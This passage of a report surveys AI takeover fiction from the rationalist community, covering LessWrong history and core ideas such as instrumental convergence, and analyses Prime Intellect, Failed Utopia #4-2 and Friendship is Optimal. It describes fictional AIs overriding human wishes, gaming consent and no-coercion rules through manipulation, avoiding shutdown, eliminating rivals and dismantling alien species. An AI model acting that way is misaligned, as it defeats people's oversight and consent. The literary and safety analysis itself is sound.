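# AI takeover fiction written within the AI risk and rationalist communities

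## Who writes this fiction and which ideas it takes for granted

AI takeover fiction from the AI risk and rationalist communities includes novels, web serials, fan fiction and short stories about artificial minds that gain control of the world, or could. People who work on AI safety write much of it, alongside regulars of the online forums where the subject developed. Each AI in these stories pursues a goal that its makers gave it, sometimes by accident, and causes harm because it pursues that goal so well, rarely because it hates anyone. A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended, and most of these plots illustrate misalignment.

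The category has no sharp boundary. Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994, before the community had any institutions, and John McCrae, who wrote the superhero serial *Worm* as Wildbow, came from outside it. This report includes both works because readers in the community adopted them. It also includes a few stories without computers, in which an alien or a god stands in for the AI.

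### The institute and the forum

The community's oldest institution is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that getting such a machine to share humane values was an unsolved problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to solving it. Its aim was *Friendly AI*, its term for a superintelligence (a mind far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task) whose goals are good for people. The institute later changed its name because, MIRI (2013) explained, Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and two organizations called "Singularity" would confuse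 people.

According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the forum grew out of Yudkowsky's frustration with SL4, a mailing list he ran from about 2001, where he found that his correspondents could not reason in ways he thought obvious. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. When that failed he went back to research, but it went slowly, and he decided that he would have to train people to think before they could help him. From November 2006 he wrote essays on Overcoming Bias, a group blog, with the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 those essays became the starting material for a new community site, LessWrong. The site's traffic peaked between 2011 and 2013, at over 15,000 page views a day.

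Yudkowsky's earliest AI stories appeared on Overcoming Bias as ordinary posts among the essays, and readers might have read the matching argument the week before. That is much of the reason the stories are short and skip the background, and why some read like examples taken out of a lecture.

Around 2013 many of the central writers left LessWrong for their own blogs and projects. According to the site's own history, Yudkowsky left to do AI research, for which he finally had enough financial support. The wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes him as switching his main effort to fan fiction at about the same time. The two accounts may well describe different parts of his work in the same years, but fiction was clearly more than a hobby for the community's best-known author. LessWrong declined until 2017, when a new team under Oliver Habryka took it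 over, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*.

### Rational fiction

In March 2009 Yudkowsky asked his readers where he could find stories that teach good thinking. He argued in *Rationalist Fiction* (2009) that Sherlock Holmes did not qualify because nobody can go home and do what Holmes does. The right clue turns up as if by magic, and the long chain of deduction always comes out true. Yudkowsky took his standard from A. E. van Vogt's *Null-A* novels. The hero must have learned techniques that other people in his society also study, the author must state at least some of them, and the reader must be inside the hero's head while he uses them, rather than getting the explanation at the end as in a detective story. The only other writer he could name who met all three requirements was Marc Stiegler. A commenter made the fair point that Holmes usually explains one deduction to his client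 early on, which gives the reader a template for solving the main case.

Eleven months later Yudkowsky began posting his own attempt, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In it, Harry's adoptive father is an Oxford professor, and Harry is educated in science at home before going to Hogwarts, where he runs experiments on magic. The story ran from February 2010 to March 2015, with 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words. Yudkowsky signed it "Less Wrong", and on the *More Info* page of the story's website he directs readers who want to learn what Harry knows to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's collected essays. Some readers found the Less Wrong forum that way.

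Other authors applied the method to other settings, and a genre formed. In *rational fiction*, the world follows consistent rules and the characters, including villains, solve problems by thinking. Fanlore's *Rational Fic*, an entry in a wiki about fan culture, reports that the genre's Reddit community's criteria also include clever characters who use their knowledge and resources, clear motives, and a climax that depends on an intelligent solution. *Rationalist fiction* is a narrower category that also tries to show or teach better reasoning.

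According to Fanlore, critics find the genre cold and condescending, and some call it a power fantasy for people who like to feel clever. Others think the definition is empty, since any decent story needs consistent rules and believable motives. But the definition does constrain stories about AI. If villains must think, an author cannot let the machine forget to guard its off switch, or stop to gloat while the hero finds a way out. The machine has to do whatever would best serve its goal, and the people can win only by overcoming a machine that does this.

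This suits the community's picture of AI as an *optimizer*, a system that searches for actions that push the world towards one measured goal. It also biases the fiction against AIs that are muddled or weakly pursue several goals, because they make poor antagonists by the genre's rules, however plausible they might be as engineering.

Most of this work is free. Fan fiction uses other people's characters, so its writers can rarely sell it. J. K. Rowling and her agents refused a Russian publisher's request to publish *Methods of Rationality* commercially. Writers post chapter by chapter on fan-fiction archives, forums or their own sites, and readers guess at the solution and argue about it while the story is running. Alexander Wales published *The Metropolitan Man*, a Superman story told mostly from Lex Luthor's side, between May and July 2014. Fanlore's article *The Metropolitan Man* reports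 more than 500 reviews on one site and describes the ending as the most disputed part. Without a publisher, a serial can also run to any length. However, free archives can disappear. One site devoted to rational fiction opened in 2015 and was gone by 2020.

Another form is *glowfic*, in which two or more authors write a story in alternating forum posts, each voicing some of the characters. Glowfic Wiki's *Glowfic Events and Trends* dates the first thread to September 2012. It dates the word "glowfic" to July 2014 and traces the word to the light-themed names of the early story cycles. Glowfic overlapped with rational fiction early on. Alicorn, who had written *Luminosity*, a rational version of *Twilight*, set up the glowfic authors' discussion board in March 2014. Yudkowsky later wrote under the name Iarwain, and his invented civilization of dath ilan appeared in glowfic from 2021.

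### What the stories assume

Four ideas recur so often that many of the authors no longer stop to explain them.

One idea these stories take for granted is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal. If you reverse the sign of a strong chess program's score, for example, it will search just as deeply and skillfully as before, but for the quickest way to lose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, but the stories relied on it well before then.

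New readers usually object that a truly intelligent machine would notice that its goal was stupid. The standard reply is that a machine could know exactly what people value and have no reason to act on it, just as a con man may understand his victim's hopes perfectly and use that understanding to rob her. This answers the objection, but it shows only that such a machine is possible. A takeover plot also needs the machines that engineers actually build to have strange goals, and the reply leaves open whether they will.

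During a long public debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that the default outcome is an unfriendly AI, built by researchers with only shallow insight into their own creation. He said that he was listing his positions there without justifying them. The stories mostly adopt this position as a premise, also without justifying it.

The next idea, *instrumental convergence*, is that very different goals give a machine reasons to do some of the same things, above all to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Suppose a machine's only task is to compute digits of pi. It could compute more digits with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them. It would compute no more digits if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It has these reasons even if nobody programmed in greed or a fear of death. For the same reason, an ordinary goal does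 not by itself give an AI *corrigibility*, a willingness to be corrected, changed or shut down by the people responsible for it.

Not every goal gives a machine a strong reason to seek more resources. A machine whose only goal is to pick up a hammer once, right now, gains little from a second factory. The strength of the reason depends on whether extra resources still help, how hard they are to get, and how much weight the goal gives to the distant future. Takeover writers are probably right that many simple goals do favor seeking more resources, but they still choose to give their machines such goals.

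In these stories, one machine gets far ahead of everyone else through *recursive self-improvement*. An AI good enough at designing AI improves its own design, which makes it better at finding further improvements, and the cycle repeats. For example, a program might rewrite itself to run twice as fast and then need half the time to find its next speedup.

Yudkowsky called the resulting leap "FOOM". He thought an AI would reach the threshold for it by the time it could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably much earlier. He calculated that a processor running at two billion cycles a second performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, a narrow range on the machine's own scale. He therefore saw no reason why the leap should take a length of time that humans find comfortable. He thought even a two-year leap, about 10<sup>17</sup>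 steps, would be fast enough for the argument to hold.

His readers objected at once. One pointed out that a program which learns to tidy up its loops has improved itself and then has nothing more to do, and that programmers had used such tools for decades without an intelligence explosion. Another answered that each gain speeds up the search for the next, but admitted that later gains might be harder to find and worth less. The main disagreement is still over whether returns on self-improvement grow faster than the difficulty of the next step. A third reader noted that a two-year leap, if anybody noticed it halfway through, would leave the world a year to destroy the machine. Fiction tends to assume a fast leap because it makes for a tight plot. A fast leap also makes the first mistake permanent. In Yudkowsky's default case, the young AI changes itself haphazardly and its values drift, until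 it becomes clever enough to lock in whatever values it has by then.

The last of the four, *uploading*, means copying a person's mind into a computer, where the copy lives on. For example, a machine might scan a woman's brain in full detail and a computer might then run the result. The copy remembers breakfast, asks after her children and thinks she has just woken up. Philosophers disagree about whether she is the same woman, particularly if the scan destroyed the original brain. In many of the stories, the characters argue about this, but the plot assumes that she is, or nearly is. Uploading matters to the plot because it gives power to whoever runs the computer. An uploaded person depends on them for everything she sees and hears, and for whether she can leave. An AI with uploaded subjects can give them almost anything and can also edit their minds.

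### Goals that ignore people and goals that nearly fit

One of the two main kinds of misaligned machine in this fiction has a goal unrelated to people. The community's stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which treats people as obstacles or raw material. An AI that calculates digits of pi is a similar example. Such an AI has no use for its victims once it has won, so the suspense has to come earlier, from whether anyone notices in time.

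Other AIs have a goal that is almost right. They try to give people something, perhaps happiness, so they keep people alive, and those people have to live with whatever the goal leaves out. The result is a *failed utopia*, a world that an AI has remade to please people by a rule that omits something they value. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky uses "Make people happy" as an example of an English sentence that cannot describe a Friendly AI's values. He also did not think that testing would catch the error. A rule can match its builders' intention in every trial they run and differ from it only when the machine has powers that it never had in the laboratory. The builders don't need to be wicked for this to happen, and Yudkowsky wrote that good intentions are common and easy to come by.

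His alternative was to have the machine work out what people would want on full reflection, find where those wishes support one another, and take its goals from there. He imagined that the resulting superintelligence might set up better rules for the world, fade into the background and finally vanish when nobody needed it any more. Hanson replied that an AI acting on a process its designers admire is still acting on the designers' preference, and that many people would treat its takeover as an act of war. Another reader wondered whether human goodness scales at all, or whether even a correct version of it would turn out as monstrous as the paperclips in the hands of a nearly unlimited mind. Much of the best fiction about nearly right goals explores that doubt, and its readers disagree about whether the endings are happy.

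### The works

In rough order of first publication:

- *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, by Roger Williams: novel from 1994, free online since 2002
- *That Alien Message*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky: short story in a blog post, 2008
- *Failed Utopia #4-2*, by Yudkowsky: short story in a blog post, 2009
- *Three Worlds Collide*, by Yudkowsky: novella in blog installments, 2009
- *Worm*, by Wildbow: web serial, 2011 to 2013
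- *Friendship is Optimal*, by Iceman: *My Little Pony* fan fiction, 2012, with later stories by other hands
- *The Metropolitan Man*, by Alexander Wales: Superman fan fiction in 13 chapters, 2014
- *Crystal Society*, by Max Harms: novel, 2016, the first of a trilogy
- The dath ilan threads, by Yudkowsky (as Iarwain) and co-authors: glowfic, from 2021
- *Red Heart*, by Harms: novel, 2025
- *On Fleshling Safety*, by Yudkowsky: short story in dialogue, 2025

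## The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect and Failed Utopia #4-2: wishes granted too literally

Stories about failed utopias are older than the community that gave them that name. In July 1947 the magazine *Astounding* ran Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", in which sleek black robots called humanoids arrive in an ordinary town and offer to do everyone's work. Their inventor gave them a single directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prime Directive*, the humanoids put guarding people from harm first. They obey an order only if it is perfectly safe, which rules out most things worth doing.

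Underhill, who sells a rival make of robot, soon has humanoids driving his car and cooking his family's meals, and he cannot get rid of them. People who stay unhappy get brain surgery that makes them content. Underhill's lodger turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. He tries to destroy the machinery that controls them, fails, and comes back from his own operation cheerfully convinced that he imagined it all. Underhill hurries to assure the humanoids that he is happy too. At the end he sits with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

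Williamson wrote *With Folded Hands* soon after the atomic bombings of Japan, when he was worried that inventions made with the best intentions might turn out disastrously. William H. Stoddard's appreciation of the story treats it as a reply to the kind robots his readers already knew. In Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s, people who fear robots are ignorant or superstitious. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* contrasts these stories with Williamson's, which gives people a better reason to fear robots by making them too eager to help.

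### A machine that may not let anyone die

Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* follows a machine that has almost unlimited power and the three laws that Asimov's robots obey. The First Law forbids it to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

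Its programmer, Lawrence, only wants a computer that can hold a convincing conversation. When Williams introduces him, he is proudly watching an earlier model, Intellect 39, talk to visitors who doubt that computers can think. Intellect 39's only face is a low-resolution camera, but it has learned to imitate expressions with the camera's focus and a red status light. The next machine, Prime Intellect, runs on processors that exploit a newly discovered quirk of physics. Prime Intellect studies the quirk and learns to use it to move and rearrange matter anywhere.

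After that, the plot follows almost deductively from the First Law, particularly the words "through inaction". A weak machine can easily obey them, because it does not *allow* a death that it cannot prevent. As the machine gains power, it can prevent more deaths, so the law requires more of it. Once Prime Intellect can cure Caroline, a woman dying of cancer, it has to, and then it has to cure everybody else. It must also stop murder, accidents and old age, because they are harms too. Even then, people in the physical world remain at some risk. Prime Intellect removes that risk by moving humanity into a simulated world, where nothing can happen to anyone without its permission. Williams calls this event the Change.

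After the Change, the Second Law requires Prime Intellect to carry out people's orders, which it does at once, so anyone can have any house, body or landscape they ask for. But the First Law outranks the Second, and restoring the old world would expose billions of people to death, so Lawrence cannot undo what he made by telling it to stop. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on the novel's website, Williams refers to a "Second Law lock-out" and treats it as a programmer's failure to get Friendliness right. He excuses Lawrence because the Change effectively happens in 1988, before anyone had done serious work on goal systems that might prevent it.

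Caroline never asked for the cure, and centuries later she still resents it. She has become a celebrity among people who stage their own deaths for sport. Prime Intellect can grant their requests to die because it can bring anyone back, so death is no longer a lasting harm. The novel's violent and sexual scenes are extreme, and Williams warns readers about them on the opening page, but they are part of the argument. Caroline goes to extremes because nothing milder feels as if it matters when she knows that even a storm at sea, which she can have on request, cannot drown her for good.

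Caroline eventually finds Lawrence, and they end the simulated world together. They are left on an empty Earth with no tools, where people will once again grow old and die. Williams does not seem to have considered this an unqualified success. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, a note on a sequel he had outlined, he wrote that two new characters would succeed where Caroline and Lawrence had failed, though not without loss.

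Williams makes a stronger case against the Three Laws than against Prime Intellect. Lawrence's rules, written for a talking computer, would plausibly produce the Change in a machine that controls matter. The novel is less convincing that the Change is bad for people in general, because Williams mostly shows it through a woman who hates it. Someone who had lost a child in 1987 might think better of a world in which nobody dies.

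### One hundred and seven precautions

Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2", posted in January 2009, tells a similar story in a few pages. Stephen Grass wakes in a windowless stone cell. He looks younger, and a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back, but his wedding ring is gone. A woman more beautiful than anyone he has ever met is crying in the corner and insisting that it is not her fault. Then a withered figure appears and explains how it came to exist, in the form of a fairy tale.

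In "Failed Utopia #4-2", a fool who was "very nearly wise" found an infant genie and raised it to grant one wish, that people be happy. He believed this wish contained every other good wish. He taught the genie that hard work raises people up and that love lasts when possessions do not. He also gave it 107 precautions, including that it must not want to lie, to arrange people's lives like flowers, or to tamper with anyone's mind or personality. One day the genie grew up in about three hours. A woman in the story explains that it is a self-improving artificial intelligence that somebody programmed wrong.

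The AI has stopped Stephen's aging, made his body heal from any injury and stay healthy even on cake, and put guards in the air to prevent killing. But it has also concluded that men and women cannot make each other as happy as other partners could. It has therefore moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created a new kind of person to suit each sex. It expects humanity to be considerably happier from about next week. The woman in the cell, a *verthandi*, is one of these new people and is five minutes old. Stephen will not see his wife and daughter for decades, until the colonists have reinvented space travel.

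Most of the precautions work. The AI is so careful about honesty that it will not call itself an artificial intelligence until the woman has used the term, because Stephen would draw false conclusions from it. It also leaves his mind alone. Only the rule about arranging lives looks broken, and the AI may read that rule narrowly, since it has rearranged the planets but left the inhabitants to run their own lives. The marriages break up because of the rule against tampering with minds. The AI says that it could reconcile the desires of men and women only by altering them, which it does not want to do, so it takes the best remaining option and makes new partners.

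The fool deliberately gave people's own objections no weight in the AI's programming, because he knew that people are often wrong about what will make them happy. When Stephen protests, the AI replies that it can already predict every argument he will make. It knows how people would have wanted it programmed, but it was not programmed to care about that.

One precaution does give people some power over the AI, which dies if 90 percent of humanity asks for its death. The count stands at 89.8 percent when Stephen adds his request, and moments later the AI vanishes, but everything it did remains in place. Stephen walks out under two small moons, whispers his wife's name and vomits on the new grass.

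This shutdown rule is a poor substitute for corrigibility, because it lets people kill the AI only after it has finished and never lets them correct it. Readers wondered why a machine that predicts every argument did not foresee the vote and avoid it. The most likely answer, given by one reader, is that the rule makes the AI stop at 90 percent but gives it no reason to keep the count below that. Another reader suggested that the fool attached a large reward to dying on request and that the AI upset everybody to collect it, which the text does not rule out.

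### Getting your mother out of the building

Yudkowsky had made the underlying argument in 2007, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In its thought experiment, your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot reach her. You are carrying an Outcome Pump, a small time machine with no mind of its own that keeps resetting time until it gets an outcome you have specified.

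You can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If an outcome would ordinarily happen with probability *p*, and the pump resets it with probability *r*, its final probability is proportional to *p* × (1 − *r*). For a fair coin, if the reset chance is 99 percent for heads and 1 percent for tails, the final odds are 99 to 1 in favor of tails. To get as much as possible of something, you lower the reset chance as the amount goes up.

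The pump does not understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to favor futures in which she is further from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button and strongly avoids futures in which you press it, but a burning beam kills you before you can.

If you try again and forbid explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. You can forbid that too, but no list of banned events will ever capture everything you want. You want her alive, unburned, and preferably not traumatized. You would sacrifice the family dog to save her but would rather not, and you would not trade a stranger's life for hers. A human rescuer needs none of this spelled out, because blowing up the building would not occur to him. It does not occur to you either when you make the wish, for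 the same reason, so the wish sounds much safer than it is.

Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if it includes all of human morality. A full description of what you value is finite but long, and you cannot tell beforehand which part will matter for the way the genie chooses to grant your wish. A genie is safe only if it judges outcomes as you do, and then you hardly need to make a wish. By listing 107 precautions, the fool makes the same mistake as someone who forbids explosions, on a larger scale.

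One reader objected that the explosion does not follow from the way the pump works. Suppose ordinary rescues are ten thousand times as common as well-timed gas explosions. The pump will then produce the explosion only if a body flying through the air is more than ten thousand times as likely to escape a reset as a woman standing on the pavement. If you merely asked for her to be a hundred meters away within twenty minutes, you would probably get the fire brigade. This is a good objection, and it suggests a real safety measure, which is to optimize less strongly. But that does not help with the machines in takeover stories, which optimize as strongly as they can.

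Other readers tried to use the user's later approval as a safeguard. One would accept only futures in which he had typed a long password to show that he was satisfied. He admitted that the pump might give him a future in which something had rewired his brain, though he thought a proper rescue was much more likely. A commenter on "Failed Utopia #4-2" proposed wishing for a future in which he would not regret the wish. Others replied that the genie could remove his capacity for regret or kill him. He answered that he meant his present self, fully informed about the future, but that raises the problem of how to inform a human mind about everything without turning it into a different mind.

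In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as a prediction that AI would fail to understand human values. He wrote that his point was about how much an AI would have to *want*, which is separate from what it could predict. People still disagree about whether language models that grasp human intentions weaken the argument. The 2009 story already separates what an AI wants from what it understands, since its AI understands Stephen completely.

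### The readers who would have moved in

"Failed Utopia #4-2" drew more than 260 comments, many from people who liked the world it describes. One called it an epic improvement on the present. Another thought that most people alive would prefer it to their current lives. They pointed out that nobody ages or gets murdered, that everyone has a devoted partner, and that families can meet again in a few decades, which is not long for people who will live indefinitely.

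Yudkowsky wrote that he found this "a bit shocking". He wondered whether his readers were being contrary, and how bad he would have to make a utopia before they stopped defending it. But he conceded that he would probably press a button that swapped the real world for this one, because people are dying now and the swap would buy time for a better attempt. He did not think the scenario likely, since most programmers as careless as the fool would get everyone killed. A reader suggested the word "mehtopia" for a future much better than the present but much worse than it could have been, and Yudkowsky approved of it. Years later, a LessWrong post called *My favorite depiction of utopia* still listed the story among "utopian (or utopia-adjacent)" worlds.

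Other readers were horrified by what was supposed to console them. One wrote that by the time the men could build spacecraft, they would be too happy to want their wives back, because nobody can sulk for twenty years in surroundings that a superintelligence has designed to cheer him up. He immediately gave Yudkowsky's institute twenty dollars. Years later he returned to say that he now disagreed with his earlier comment. He thought the new world was clearly better overall, even though some people lose by it, and he suspected that his horror had been partly a political display.

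In a later discussion, one reader objected that the story seems to be written as if there are exactly two genders, everyone is heterosexual, and men and women have no use for each other except romance. The reader said that even a five-year-old would ask about his friends who are girls. Alicorn, who wrote *Luminosity*, had made a related point under the original post, listing siblings, children, parents and friends among the people worth crossing space to see. Several people found the verthandi cloyingly selfless. Yudkowsky asked them to have some sympathy for someone who had been alive for five minutes and did not yet have a name. He also asked whether as many women would have called the world perfectly fine if the story had been about Stephen's wife and her new partner.

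The story's defenders replied that the AI is the villain and its opinions are not the author's. They also noted that the scene lasts about ten minutes and that Stephen is in shock, so he is unlikely to mention his female colleagues. This only partly answers the criticism. Because the AI is honest and superintelligent, the reader has to accept its claim that men and women are too badly matched to make each other as happy as they could be as a fact about the story's world, and Yudkowsky chose that fact. The premise is also a distraction, because the argument about precautions would work equally well if the AI had separated people by their taste in music.

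### Is the goal wrong, or only the scenery?

Twelve or thirteen days before *Failed Utopia #4-2* appeared, Yudkowsky published *Serious Stories*, an essay on why utopias are so hard to write. He claimed that you would not actually want to live in any utopia anyone has constructed, and credited George Orwell with much the same observation. Part of the difficulty is that fiction needs things to go wrong. Writing manuals recommend conflict, and the blunter ones describe stories as being about people's pain. Yudkowsky had once assumed that nobody could write a story set after AI had gone well, since no one in it would be suffering. This began to bother him because a story in which nothing ever goes wrong is painful to read, and he wondered whether such a life would be painful to live.

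The essay belongs to a series on what he called *fun theory*, the study of what would make a very long and very safe life worth having. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about the long-term future, later wrote in *Visualizing Utopia* that utopias put people off because they sound homogeneous and alien as well as dull. He argued that they sound homogeneous because an author can describe only a few ways of living, and alien because most people are uncomfortable with anything very unlike the present.

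This gives readers some reason to distrust their own disgust. Yudkowsky argued in *Eutopia is Scary* that even a thoroughly good future would shock people from the present who arrived without time to adapt. If he is right, Stephen cannot tell from feeling sick on Mars whether the AI has failed. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky advised authors to imagine a typical day for someone who has lived in utopia for a while, because the first moment of hearing the good news is misleading. One reader pointed out that the first moment of hearing bad news is misleading too. "Failed Utopia #4-2" ends within minutes of the worst thing that has ever happened to Stephen, and an AI that does not lie has told him that he will feel better in a week. Williams's novel gives stronger evidence of a failed utopia, because Caroline has had centuries to get used to her world and still wants to leave.

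Stephen's AI is plainly misaligned, even if half of LessWrong would like to live in the world it made, because it admits that it knows how people would have wanted it programmed and is doing something else. Readers' tastes matter for the further question of how much has been lost. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, counts one future as twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between the better future and extinction is worth the same as the lesser one for certain. By that measure, a reader could prefer Mars to the present and still think that the fool lost most of what he could have had.

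People want different things, so the lack of any way to decline is a serious defect in all three worlds. Underhill cannot send the humanoids away, Caroline cannot die for good, and Stephen cannot go home to his wife. A right to refuse would have let the enthusiasts have their life on Mars without forcing it on Stephen. But it would not solve the whole problem, because a machine that can predict every argument can also choose when and how to make its offer. CelestAI, the ruler of *Friendship is Optimal*, is very good at getting people to say yes.

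## Friendship is Optimal and the fan fiction built on it

*Friendship is Optimal* is a novella that a writer known as Iceman published online in November 2012. Its artificial intelligence, CelestAI, runs a game based on *My Little Pony: Friendship is Magic*, a children's cartoon that had picked up a large adult following. Her one goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". Her programmer made consent a condition of uploading people, so she has to get them to agree.

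Iceman wanted to draw attention to AI safety, especially to what might happen if somebody got an AI's goal mostly right. He circulated a draft on LessWrong, and readers helped him edit it. The novella then appeared in parts on FIMFiction, an archive of pony fan fiction. It is only loosely fan fiction, because the plot begins in the real world, where the toy company Hasbro owns the cartoon, and readers who have never seen an episode can follow it.

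### How the goal produces the plot

Hanna runs Hofvarpnir Studios and is one of the world's leading experts on AI. According to the *Friendship is Optimal* entry on TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, the studio shut down Loki, an AI she had built for an earlier game, after it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. She fears that a badly programmed AI will destroy humanity, so she is in a hurry to build a good one. When Hasbro wants a studio for its pony game, Hanna takes the contract and puts a general AI in charge of the game. The AI takes the form of Princess Celestia, who rules the ponies' country of Equestria in the cartoon.

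The AI's goal includes ponies because of a licensing deal. TV Tropes faults Hanna for this, since she was rich enough to build an AI without them. But the mistake is believable, because people with an ambitious project often take whatever money is on offer, along with its conditions.

CelestAI must learn a player's values before she can satisfy them. She controls every other character in the game, so she can learn from each conversation. David, a lonely young man, meets Butterscotch, a shy unicorn whom another pony is bullying. He advises her to block the bully and becomes her friend, and the game raises his kindness score by two points. Nobody explains what the points mean, but players like to see their scores rise, and CelestAI learns which scores each player will work to raise.

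CelestAI can do only a limited amount for players through a screen, since they still have to go to work and eventually grow old and die. If she uploads a player, she can read the whole mind, control everything it experiences and keep it running indefinitely. Hanna never told her how much satisfaction is enough, so by CelestAI's measure everybody should upload. She invents a way to do this, which destroys the original body, and calls the process emigrating to Equestria.

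The requirement "through friendship and ponies" allows more kinds of life than you might expect. Everyone who emigrates becomes a pony, and CelestAI edits their mind enough that they can walk on four legs and find other ponies attractive. Each lives in a *shard*, a private region that CelestAI designs around that person. David, now called Light Sparks, has to learn magic from the beginning, probably because he values working things out for himself. Others spend their time drinking, and some fight, because that is what they value. Ponies are vegetarian, but CelestAI grows plants that taste of meat for anyone who misses it.

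The goal also gives CelestAI a reason to get rid of competitors. A depressed programmer accidentally creates an AI that plans to freeze every human face in something like a smile, and CelestAI destroys that AI just before it releases a plague to do so. She then deletes Hanna's research from every server she can break into and persuades programmers who know too much to emigrate. She wants a monopoly only because a rival with another goal would leave people's values unsatisfied, which is an example of instrumental convergence.

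Iceman deliberately avoided the shortcut taken in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. Hanna daydreams that her AI might discover a basic physical law and become omnipotent at once, then scolds herself for magical thinking. CelestAI does get nanotechnology that no engineer today could build, but for most of the novella her main advantages are speed and a superhuman knowledge of psychology.

### How much protection consent gives

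CelestAI must have a person's verbal or written consent before she uploads or alters them. Hanna meant this rule to protect people, and CelestAI never breaks it. The rule is weak because a person only has to say the right words, and need not understand them or be in a fit state to say them. CelestAI is also forbidden to coerce anyone, but her program's definition of coercion doesn't include arranging events until somebody gives in.

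Iceman illustrates this through Lars, an executive at the studio who despises the ponies but likes the money. CelestAI maneuvers him into visiting one of her emigration centers, where he gets drunk on one virtual beer, apparently because she has put alcohol in his bloodstream. A furious restaurant owner smashes a statue with a frying pan and then threatens Lars with the pan, and Lars agrees to emigrate.

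He spends an unhappy first month as a pony named Hoppy Times. Then he learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it, and asks her to. He complains that she should have arranged things so that he would come to want the change. She stares at him until he realizes that she did, by using the month of misery to get his second consent.

The rule also lets CelestAI ask again after every no, but makes a yes permanent. Even a yes shouted in frustration counts, according to TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' afterthoughts about the story. If each request has a probability *p* of getting a yes, the chance of still being human after *n* requests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If CelestAI asks a stubborn man every day, and each request has a one in a thousand chance of getting a yes, the chance that he is still human after ten years is about 2.6 percent.

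Real refusals are not independent in this way. A man who has said no three thousand times has probably made up his mind, so he is more likely to refuse again. But CelestAI also learns from each refusal what to try next, which lowers his chances of holding out.

Each person who emigrates makes life harder for those who stay, so CelestAI does not need to win every argument. The terminally ill emigrate early because they have little to lose. People with necessary but unpleasant jobs follow, and the services that everyone else depends on begin to fail. Lars finds that his fortune buys less and less. Even if each of these people consented to leave, nobody consented to everyone else leaving. CelestAI can also penalize refusal directly. She lets one man die rather than give him medical help, presumably because fewer people would agree to emigrate if she treated those who refused.

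Hanna could have written a better rule, one that required a sober yes, repeated over a year and followed by a trial period with a way back. Lars would probably have stayed human under that rule, but David might not have. CelestAI plays on David's failures with women, telling him that they chase a minority of "bad boys" and that people have lied to him about it. TV Tropes points out that this works, though the novella leaves unclear whether it is true. Consent normally protects us because the person asking cannot predict us very well and because we can talk to a friend first, but David's closest friend is Butterscotch, whom CelestAI controls.

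Some readers found the persuasion in *Friendship is Optimal* unconvincing. One enthusiastic Goodreads reviewer balked only at Lars, who swears he will never enter the game and then gives in after one scare with a frying pan. A hostile reviewer there complained that the people exist mainly to make idiotic decisions and lose arguments to the machine. This is a fair complaint. Iceman decides who gives in, so his plot is not evidence that a superintelligence could persuade nearly anyone. It does show that Hanna's rule would offer little protection against one that could.

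### Who counts as human

CelestAI never persuades the last man on Earth. Shortly after he dies, she begins turning the planet into computers, which kills everything still alive on it. She then does the same to the rest of the galaxy and sends copies of herself to other galaxies.

The goal Hanna gave CelestAI covers human values, so CelestAI needs a definition of a human, which seems to depend on the structure of the brain. In a distant galaxy she finds a six-limbed species whose brains meet the definition, and she persuades them to emigrate too. She takes apart other intelligent species for raw material, without hostility, because their values aren't part of her goal.

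Hanna's definition would have worked in a game, where every player was human and nobody had to decide how to value aliens. It failed only when CelestAI became powerful enough to reach other stars. Yudkowsky expected testing to miss this kind of error.

By contrast, the ponies that CelestAI creates do count. According to TV Tropes, Iceman has said that she values them as much as humans. She gives Butterscotch a full mind once David has emigrated, and edits out much of the bullying in Butterscotch's past. One Goodreads reviewer describes a conversation in which a pony argues that her childhood really happened, even though she did not exist at the time. Her reasons are that her memories form a consistent causal chain leading to what she does now, and that her childhood friends remember the same events. But CelestAI wrote the friends' memories too, so their agreement does not support her claim.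 The argument is stronger as a claim about who Butterscotch is, because her invented past shapes her character just as a real one would.

Giving created ponies equal weight creates a problem for CelestAI's goal, because she can design ponies that are very easy to please. If she is trying to maximize satisfaction, she seems to have good reason to fill her computers with such ponies and devote little computing power to difficult former humans like Lars. In the novella she does nearly the opposite and creates ponies to suit the humans. Humanity's happy ending therefore depends on the details of how she adds up satisfaction, and Hanna may not have realized how lucky she was.

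### Utopia, horror or both

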